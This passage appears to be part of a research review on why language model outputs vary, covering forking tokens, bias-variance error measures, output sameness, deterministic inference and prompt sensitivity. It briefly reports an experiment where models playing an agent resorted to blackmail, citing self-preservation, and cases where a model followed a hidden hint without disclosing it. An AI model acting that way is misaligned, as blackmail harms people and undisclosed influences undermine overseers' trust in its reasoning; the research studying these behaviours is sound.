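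One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At the 34th token, the model began to write "Mia Sara", who was born on June 19, 1967, and after that nearly every continuation ended with her. The model's confidence would have been almost 100 percent if measured at the last token, compared with about 40 percent at the first.

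Bigelow and colleagues use the term "forking token" for a position where the choice of token sharply changes the likely answer. Some are obvious in hindsight, such as the name of an actress, but others look harmless. In a school maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63 percent of the replies on a letter puzzle, 43 percent on MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions), 27 percent on school maths, 7 percent on short stories, and none on a simple coin-flip puzzle. These figures come from only 30 questions per task, because each question took about a million tokens to analyse. The study also estimated that a reply had a 13 to 33 percent chance, depending on the task, of finishing without drawing any token that would sharply change the likely answer.

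When two tokens are about equally likely, it is hard to predict which one will be sampled, but the choice may not affect the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which a search for uncertain tokens would flag even though both lead to the same outcome. In the paper's method, the only way to tell whether a choice is a fork, meaning that it changes the outcome, is to continue the text from each option several times and compare the endings.

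The 2024 curves were jagged, which made GPT-3.5 look sensitive to almost every token. Much of that jaggedness was probably measurement noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 1.77 billion tokens in total. For two questions, they drew 1,000 continuations per option. With that many samples, the curves were flat or drifted slowly almost everywhere, with sharp jumps at a few forks. The noise also shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if it came from limited sampling and not from the model.

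In these models, most tokens hardly affect the final answer, but a few, the forks, affect it a great deal. Because neighbouring positions between forks are similar, Bigelow and colleagues could pool their samples there and find the forks with about a quarter of the effort. However, the questions were all multiple choice, and the replies were short by current standards, at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model.

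A prompt can also change the outcome without any single fork, by influencing many small choices that are each too slight to look like a mistake. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. They collected 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, pasted what remained into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 endings. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they pasted in more sentences. The model also wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a second thought, 30 percent less frequently when the hint was present.

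Resampling can also correct the impression given by a single transcript. In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, four models played an AI agent in a scenario where the agent could resort to blackmail. Some transcripts included sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. When the researchers resampled from those sentences, the idea disappeared after one to four attempts, and its absence barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

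All of this analysis happens after the fact. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) resamples after each reasoning step to find where a model settles on a course of action, but notes that this can't be done in deployment because it requires generating the rest of the reply many times.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a model makes the same mistake every time, its users can learn what to avoid, which is harder when the mistakes vary from run to run. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of several models' error is consistent and how much varies. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and was motivated by the safety question of whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal.

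The method borrows a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. Statisticians usually measure both across many models trained on different data, but Hägele and colleagues measured them across many runs of one fixed model. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so it ranges from 0 (every error is systematic) to 1 (every error is inconsistent).

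Suppose two coding assistants take the same two tests, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Assistant A always passes the first test and always fails the second. Assistant B passes each test half the time.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Assistants A and B both fail half of their tests. For pass-or-fail scores like these, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed test would pass if the model tried again. That chance is zero for A and one half for B.

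On multiple-choice questions, each run gives a probability for every option, and Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula built on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = sum over options of p × ln(p / q)

It is zero when the two are the same. Let y be the distribution that puts all its probability on the right answer, and let f be the model's distribution in one run. The error of that run is −ln of the probability that f gives to the right answer. To get the average distribution f̄, take the mean of the log-probabilities for each option across runs, turn these means back into probabilities, and rescale them to sum to 1. Then

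mean error = D(y ‖ f̄) + mean of D(f̄ ‖ f)

where the first term is the bias² and the second is the variance.

Models C and D answer a question with two options. C gives the right option a probability of 0.3 in every run, while D gives it 0.9 in half of its runs and 0.1 in the other half. Both have an average error of 1.204, which is −ln 0.3 for C and the average of 0.105 and 2.303 for D. C never varies, so its error is all bias. D's average distribution is 50-50, so its bias² is ln 2, or 0.693, and the remaining 0.511 is variance. D's error-incoherence is therefore 0.42, compared with 0 for C.

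The study tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks were MMLU, the harder science questions of GPQA, real software faults from SWE-bench, and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The study sampled each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, each sample's prompt also included a different random set of worked examples, so part of the variance on those two benchmarks comes from the changed prompts and not just from token sampling.

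Across all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, or with the number of actions on SWE-bench. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also split the runs of each question at the median length. The longer runs were clearly more inconsistent but about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample to one question about being disconnected.

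Model size had a less regular effect. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Bigger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew, so the remaining mistakes were more often the same across runs. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose slightly, though the data were noisy. Similarly, when the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve, bias shrank faster than variance as the networks grew.

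Averaging several runs reduces variance but not bias. In a test that sampled 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini, the variance of an averaged answer was inversely proportional to the number of runs averaged, up to 32. Averaging works for answering questions, but not for agent actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### Objections and later measurements

Within days of the study, RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would therefore score as highly incoherent even though it almost never errs, and a broken model that gives one answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. A test that passes 99 percent of the time does have a high error-incoherence, 0.99, because nearly every failure would disappear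 on a second try.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that this is intended, because the measure describes what errors look like when they happen, not the total error. Sohl-Dickstein would also rather have the first model in RobertM's example, since any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ from run to run. Another reply from the study's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. That name is uglier but much clearer, and it doesn't imply that a model with a high score can't follow a plan.

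The two sides also disagree about how error-incoherence changes with model size. RobertM points out that in most of the experiments it stayed the same or fell as models grew, and that for Google's Gemma 3 models it fell on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein says it clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. However, one of those is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organizations by how intelligent and how coherent they seem, and the other is the optimizer experiment. The evidence from actual language models is mixed, and Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship as inconsistent in a revised blog post. They also state in the post that total error falls as models grow and that "frontier" refers to the summer of 2025. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

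Sohl-Dickstein calls the link with reasoning length "extremely robust", and RobertM didn't dispute it. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but questions what it shows about models. A short argument may justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can justify more, and in that case the pattern would come from the questions. This is a fair objection to the comparison within questions, but it matters less for forecasting, because long reasoning would still be a sign that another run may end differently.

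Later work suggests that the length of the reasoning is an incomplete guide. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) examined 23 combinations of a model and a test set. In 14 of them, signs of uncertainty early in the reasoning predicted failure at least as well as the whole text did, which is consistent with the model committing to a wrong path early. In the other nine, predictions kept improving until the end of the reasoning. The length of the reasoning did not differ systematically between the two patterns.

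*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (October 2026) reports a finding that seems at first to contradict Hägele and colleagues. It measures the share of wrong answers to each question that match the most common wrong answer. For many questions, that share was 100 percent. Agreement was higher in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

Both results can be true. Model D from the example above favours the right option in half of its runs and the wrong one in the other half. Its wrong answers all agree because there is only one wrong option, yet a large part of its error is variance. The two studies measure different things, and predicting a model requires knowing both how likely it is to be wrong and which wrong answer it will give.

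Agreement among wrong answers also limits the popular remedy of running the model several times and taking the majority answer. If a model gives the right answer in 40 percent of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60 percent, the majority of five runs will be wrong 68 percent of the time, so voting makes the result more predictable but less accurate.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) found another kind of error that more sampling won't fix. It asked seven models for probabilities that have to fit together. For example, the chance that a train is late must equal the average of the chances with and without snow, weighted by the chance of snow. Two models came within about 2 percentage points of this rule on average. The others made larger errors, which persisted when the question was reworded. These errors were mostly specific to each item, so no fixed correction would remove them. A large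 mismatch is still a useful warning, because within every model, answers that badly violated the rule were two to five times as far from the truth as answers that satisfied it.

### Different words, similar content

One might expect a model's replies to vary more for open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", than for questions with a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests, based on real messages from chatbot users, to more than 70 models. They collected 50 replies from each model to each request, sampling at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9.

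The researchers compared replies using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is close to 1 for texts that are nearly the same. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between replies was above 0.8. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were also similar, with average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models produced the same one word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

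Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the high similarity but questioned what it means. Any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will always look alike next to replies about something else. Jiang and colleagues call the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2 percent of pairs in the original study, even with settings meant to increase variety. Some sameness remains, but much less than it appeared from the first comparison.

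They also looked at which images the metaphors used. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups, rivers and weavers. In 750 new replies from 15 more recent models, 80.5 percent used a river and 13.6 percent used a weaver, which was less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Dozens of rarer images, such as fires and glaciers, also appeared. Many of the rare ones came from replies that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave just one, 85.1 percent used a river.

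Neither study includes human answers for comparison, so it is hard to judge whether this is bad for human creativity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but gave up because they suspected that most of the replies they had paid for came from language models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit.

Random sampling of tokens left the main idea of the replies almost unchanged. Nobody could have guessed the exact text of any of the 617 replies, but a person who had read only a few earlier ones, and had never seen the weights, could have predicted a river and been right more than four times out of five.

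The models may still be able to produce the other ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told them to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the replies varied much more by the researchers' measures, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable replies fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could be due to chance.

### Whether to remove the randomness

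Researchers disagree about whether variation between runs is a fault. Removing it could help a developer who edits a prompt and gets a different reply tell whether the edit or random sampling caused the change. It could also help an auditor reproduce the exact reply a customer received. Thinking Machines, whose batch-invariant kernels produced 1,000 identical replies about Feynman, treats the variation that remains at temperature zero as a fixable bug.

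Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against deterministic inference in *Stochastic CHAOS*, writing that "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a language model computes a distribution over replies, and that reducing it to one standard reply per prompt hides how uncertain the model was and what else it might have written. They report that testing with a single greedy reply makes models look more reliable than they are, hides abilities that appear only in some runs, weakens methods that compare several lines of reasoning, and misses rare harmful replies.

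Testing a model with greedy decoding can miss failures that users will see if the product uses sampling. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 97 percent of runs at temperature 1, and its greedy reply is also a refusal. A tester who uses greedy decoding will find no failures, however many times they repeat the test, but users of the product will get a dangerous reply in 3 percent of runs. Joshi and colleagues add that once an attacker finds a prompt that works on a deterministic system, it will work every time. That also lets the developer reproduce the fault and check the repair.

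Joshi and colleagues start their paper by separating two kinds of randomness, and keeping them apart settles much of the dispute. The random draw is deliberate and reflects the model's probabilities. Rounding differences are a side effect of how busy the server is, and are a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. Fixing the arithmetic doesn't require greedy decoding. A tester with batch-invariant kernels can run a prompt with seeds 1 to 1,000, get 1,000 varied replies, and give the seeds to a colleague, who can reproduce every reply on the same set-up. Joshi and colleagues' objections apply to testing or showing only one reply, and they are right about that.

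They distinguish three goals for an operator. Bitwise determinism means getting exactly the same output each time. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same, even if single replies differ. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the result of the task stays the same when the wording changes. They would prioritize the last two. Debugging requires bitwise determinism, which is worth the slower server. But a company that wants to know how often its chatbot promises refunds needs stable frequencies, and bitwise determinism would probably add little to what it can learn from a few hundred ordinary samples.

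## Experiments that change the wording or the context

Repeated runs of one prompt show how much a model's replies vary by chance. But people rarely send identical prompts. They phrase the same question in different ways, make typos, paste in documents and carry on old conversations. Each of these changes the context, so the same weights may produce quite different behaviour.

### One set of weights, many functions

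Given the instruction "Translate this German word into English" followed by "Gift", a good model will write "poison". If the instruction is instead "Find a rhyme for this English word", it may write "lift". The weights and the last word of the prompt are the same in both cases. In effect, the instruction selects one of the many functions that the weights can compute, and "Gift" is the input to that function.

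Examples in the prompt can also determine what a model does. After a few pairs of German and English words, a model will usually translate the next German word without being asked to. Researchers call this in-context learning. Hidden instructions and earlier turns of a conversation have a similar effect, often on the answer to every later question.

The context has so much influence because it enters at every stage of the computation. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A model with 40 blocks draws on the context 40 times before it produces its logits, and the information collected in one block affects what the next block collects.

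### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of context on a simplified block is the same as the effect of a small change to its weights. Let x be the current token and C the context before it. A(x) is the attention layer's output for x alone, and A(C, x) is its output with the context. W is the first table of weights, or matrix, in the feed-forward network. With the context, this network starts by computing W·A(C, x). It gets exactly the same result without the context if W + ΔW replaces W, where

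d = A(C, x) − A(x)

ΔW = (W·d) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W·d, so (W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(x) + W·d = W·A(C, x). Everything later in the block then receives the same numbers.

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the context changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 1). W turns (1, 1) into (3, 3). The difference d between the two attention outputs is (0, 1), so W·d is (1, 3), and ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0). The new matrix W + ΔW has the rows (3, 1) and (3, 3), and it turns the original (1, 0) into (3, 3) as well.

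The second row of ΔW is three times the first, so ΔW has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Other changes to W would also work, but Dherin and colleagues proved that this one is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

The theorem requires A(x) to be nonzero, and this version leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For a stack of blocks with skip connections, the equivalent change also includes a vector added in each block. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a 10-layer transformer trained to fit simple linear functions, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the original result to every token position, to later blocks and to blocks with normalization. They also tested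 it on small regression problems, not on large language models.

The model never computes ΔW, and its stored weights don't change. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, even random ones, so it can't by itself explain why trained models learn from examples. Each ΔW also applies to only one token. If another token has an attention output of (0, 1), the new matrix in the example turns it into (1, 3), just as the old one did. This ΔW therefore doesn't reproduce the context's effect on that token, which requires its own ΔW.

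Still, the result shows why fixing the weights guarantees so little about behaviour. Giving the model a new context is mathematically equivalent to using a model with different weights. The formula doesn't make behaviour easier to predict, though, because finding ΔW requires running the attention layer on the context first.

### Changes that should make no difference

Changes to a prompt can affect a model's answer even when the request stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spaces. Their program, FormatSpread, samples plausible formats for a task and reports the range of a model's scores. Accuracy shifted by as much as 76 percentage points, according to a summary in *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang,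 2026). The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so comparing two models in one fixed format could be unfair to either.

Studies of paraphrases had similar results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes one by Mizrahi and colleagues with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test cases, in which rewording changed both the scores and the ranking of the models. In another, by Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

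The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also decide the answer. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to choose whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It chose option A in all four orders tested, so it was right only when "heat" came first. When "heat" came later, it still got between 32 and 44 percent of the probability.

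Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, separate two questions that accuracy mixes together: how much rewording changes a model's answers, and whether it changes them in the same way for similar inputs. They asked models to sort texts into classes, using 30 rephrasings of the instructions at temperature zero with a fixed seed. If p(y) is the share of rephrasings that lead to class y, and there are K classes, then

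sensitivity = −(sum over classes of p(y) × ln p(y)) / ln K

The normalized entropy of the answers is 0 if every rephrasing gives the same class and 1 if the answers spread evenly over all the classes. With six classes and answers split equally between "number" and "description", it is ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39.

Their second measure compares two texts that belong to the same class. If p and q are the shares for the two texts, then

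consistency = 1 − ½ × (sum over classes of |p(y) − q(y)|)

If one question gets "number" and "description" 15 times each and the other gets "number" all 30 times, their consistency is 0.5. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* instead uses "consistency" for runs under identical conditions and "robustness" for the response to changed ones. Neither measure shows whether the answers are right, since a model that always picks the same wrong class has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1.

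On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for, Llama-3-70B had a sensitivity of 0.127 and a consistency of 0.693 with the simplest prompts. Mixtral-8x7B, another open-weight model, scored 0.223 and 0.657. When Errica and colleagues left out cases with almost no sensitivity, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03, so one is almost no help in predicting the other.

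Llama's ten most sensitive TREC questions all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented. The correct class was "number", but the instructions didn't make that clear. When Errica and colleagues added a sentence explaining that dates count as numbers, the correct answers to these questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Some of the model's apparent instability therefore came from ambiguous instructions.

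### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers had blamed models for faults in the researchers' own marking. Many tests ignore the model's written reply and count the listed option with the highest probability as its answer. This method can give badly wrong results if the prompt asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B". A model that follows the instruction gives a high probability to "I" as the next word, so the probabilities of the bare letters at that point mean little. Other tests search the reply for an exact string and mark "fifty years" wrong when the answer key has "50 years".

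Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, using greedy decoding. They scored the answers with the usual methods and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

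Two further tests support the explanation. On MATH, where the usual scoring software already recognizes equivalent formulas, the rankings were about as stable with either method. The improvement also doesn't depend on newer models being better, because the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge marked its answers.

A judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts could also depend on how that prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on six features, such as length and the role given to the judge, and found that none of these features reliably made different judges agree more. In Hua and colleagues' study, however, the judge agreed closely with three human annotators overall, and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge made little difference.

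The human marks also show what the stable averages leave out. The annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27 percent, at least one template changed the result, and on GPQA's science questions the figure was 48 percent. Hua and colleagues present the 73 percent as evidence that templates hardly matter. That is fair for a benchmark's average score, but it is much less reassuring for someone who asks one question in one wording. (Rounding differences may account for some of these changes.)

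Average accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. If 10 questions out of 100 go from right to wrong and another 10 go from wrong to right, the score is the same even though 20 results have changed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with paraphrased factual and maths questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, while mismatches on individual questions reached more than 23 percent.

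### Separating wording from sampling

A different answer to a reworded question doesn't prove that the wording mattered, because a second run of the original might also have come out differently. Telling the two apart takes several runs of each wording. Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra |
| Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra | Sydney |
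| Name the Australian capital. | Sydney | Sydney |

The first run alone shows that one answer in three was wrong, but not why. The second run allows a comparison between how often runs of the same wording disagree and how often runs of different wordings disagree. Each wording gives one pair of runs, and one of these three pairs disagrees, or 33 percent. There are 12 ways to pair runs of different wordings, and 8 of those pairs disagree, or 67 percent. If wording had no effect, the two rates would be equal on average. Their difference, here 33 percentage points, estimates the average squared difference between the wordings' chances of a correct answer. This estimate is very rough with only six answers, so real studies repeat the comparison over many questions.

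Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, used this design with four models, seven wordings per question and five runs per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, results differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording. For example, Qwen-3 8B's results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, differed in 6.6 percent of pairs with the same wording and 17.2 percent of pairs with different wordings. In the twelfth combination, the model got almost every question wrong, so its results could vary little. The gap was similar with greedy decoding, where correctness differed in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases between repeated runs of one wording and in up to 16.4 percent between different wordings.

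Running one prompt five times can make a model look more reliable than it is. When Faghih and colleagues instead used five wordings of the prompt, the chance that all five answers were right fell by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, and the chance that at least one was right rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

Models with the same average accuracy can differ in how much their correctness depends on wording. Averaged over wordings, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU's exam questions. But Llama 3 was 10.0 points more likely to answer a question correctly in all five wordings, and Llama 3.1 was 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly in at least one. Llama 3 is therefore more predictable, but a user who can check the answer and reword the question can get more correct answers from Llama 3.1.

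Whether wording or sampling matters more depends on what researchers measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 percent of the variance in originality to the prompt, 41 percent to the choice of model and 11 percent to repeated sampling. For fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4 percent, the choice of model for 51 percent and repeated sampling for 34 percent.

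### Whether newer models are less sensitive

The wording of the instructions now makes very little difference to a model's average score on easy questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku used a minimal prompt, a long one that described an expert and a method, and one that asked for only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8. Shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect either. But a model that is right 98 percent of the time has few answers that a small change could flip, so these tests can't show how much such changes matter on harder questions.

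In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Extra spaces, lines or quotation marks | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
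|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray punctuation and added text hurt the large models far less than the 8B Llama, but damaged words hurt them almost as much. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language. They estimate that prompt changes account for about half of the variance in most open models' results and over a quarter for the commercial models. These figures are upper limits because each version was run only once, so they include some sampling noise.

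Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each question and left the question itself unchanged. They ran each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts, and subtracted the change expected from sampling alone. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. The average change on individual questions was as high as 4.9 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost up to 12.2 points. For Mistral Large 3, the worst-affected tenth lost 53.2 points on GPQA. Adding as few as ten tokens also had a noticeable effect.

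Their results also cover three OpenAI models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without reasoning, the worst tenth of questions lost 19.7 points with GPT-4.1, 26.2 with GPT-5.4 and 10.0 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the three, but GPT-5.4 was less steady than the older GPT-4.1. In some open models, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant increased the instability.

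Reasoning before answering usually helps. A low level of reasoning removed most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the nonsense-text experiment, but more reasoning didn't remove the remaining failures. Romanou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit for Claude Opus 4.5 with damaged words, where step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Faghih and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with and without their thinking mode. Thinking increased the share of questions that the models got right in every wording on school maths, but reduced it by 10.9 points on MMLU, where accuracy on the original wording fell by only 3.0 points.

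*Dating the Model* (2026) tested the effect of the date, which some services insert into the hidden instructions. Over one week, GPT-5.1's accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 percent, at temperature zero and without reasoning. The server's rounding may also have changed from day to day, so the date may not explain all the variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step reasoning increased the date's effect. The date influenced the first few words of the reasoning, and the rest then diverged.

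Option order still affects newer models, but usually only slightly. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude gave 29,580 answers to questions about escalation, each with five options in random order. It chose the first position 22.1 percent of the time and the second 18.8 percent. A model that ignored order would choose each position 20 percent of the time. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol no longer favoured the first option when checking answers about videos, but some position bias remained. Single answers can change even when the average barely moves. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the options changed the overall rate at which a model declined to answer by only 0.21 points, but 7.8 percent of questions switched between an answer and "unknown".

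Some judgements are less sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in a series of scenes, such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a raincoat. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, no model showed a reliable shift in how often it put the living creature first.

Sensitivity has fallen most for average scores on tasks that strong reasoning models nearly always get right. It is still considerable for damaged text, and for individual questions that a model sometimes gets wrong, especially with reasoning off.

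### The limits of a few chosen variations

Each of these experiments tests a few chosen variations out of far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and those variations are not a random sample of what users type. Faghih and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and other models check that the meaning was the same. Even a random sample of seven wordings can easily miss a problem. If one wording in ten leads to a wrong answer, all seven will give right answers 48 percent of the time. Testing more wordings can only increase the number of questions with mixed results, so the published shares of such questions are minimums.

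The effect of one change also doesn't reliably predict the effect of another. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to questions for Qwen3-8B, some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than either change alone, and the order of the two mattered. In the nonsense-text experiment, ten tokens and 10,000 tokens affected mostly different questions in GPT-5.4 (the correlation was 0.08). Different models also had trouble with different questions, so testing one model doesn't show which questions will cause trouble for another. Answers were somewhat more likely to change on questions where a model was already unsure, but this gave almost no indication of whether they would get better or worse.

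Most of these studies also used ordinary, well-meant variations. An average over such variations can't show how long it would take someone who keeps trying new wordings to make a chatbot misbehave. Changes to text also can't show how a model responds to very small disturbances, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. To test this, researchers have to alter the numbers that represent the tokens inside the network.

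## Text generation studied as a dynamical system

A dynamical system, such as a pendulum or the weather, is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. A language model fits this description while it writes, because it uses the same weights at every step to extend the text so far. Researchers have therefore used methods from physics to measure whether small disturbances grow or fade as a model runs.

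A system is chaotic if it follows a deterministic rule, stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle, and drives nearby starting points apart exponentially fast. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which they separate:

distance after n steps ≈ starting distance × e^(λn)

A positive exponent means small differences grow, and a negative one means they shrink. The formula holds only while the distance is small, because distances in a bounded system cannot grow without limit.

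One simple chaotic rule is to repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole-number part. If one run starts from 0.3 and another from 0.3000001, the difference between them doubles at each step. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576, from one ten-millionth to about 0.105, with the first run at 0.8 and the second at about 0.905. Within a few more steps, the first number is no guide to the second. The rule involves no randomness, and its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. Measuring the start ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 3.3 steps.

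### Disturbances smaller than a word

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, disturbed prompts by less than a whole token by changing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. They used greedy decoding with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1,536 numbers per token. The prompts asked for long answers, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. Each random change had a fixed overall size between 0.00025 and 0.0005.

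In about 90 percent of the compared pairs, both runs began with identical tokens. At first the disturbance was visible only in the activations, where it sometimes shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens at some step, and the distance between them jumped.

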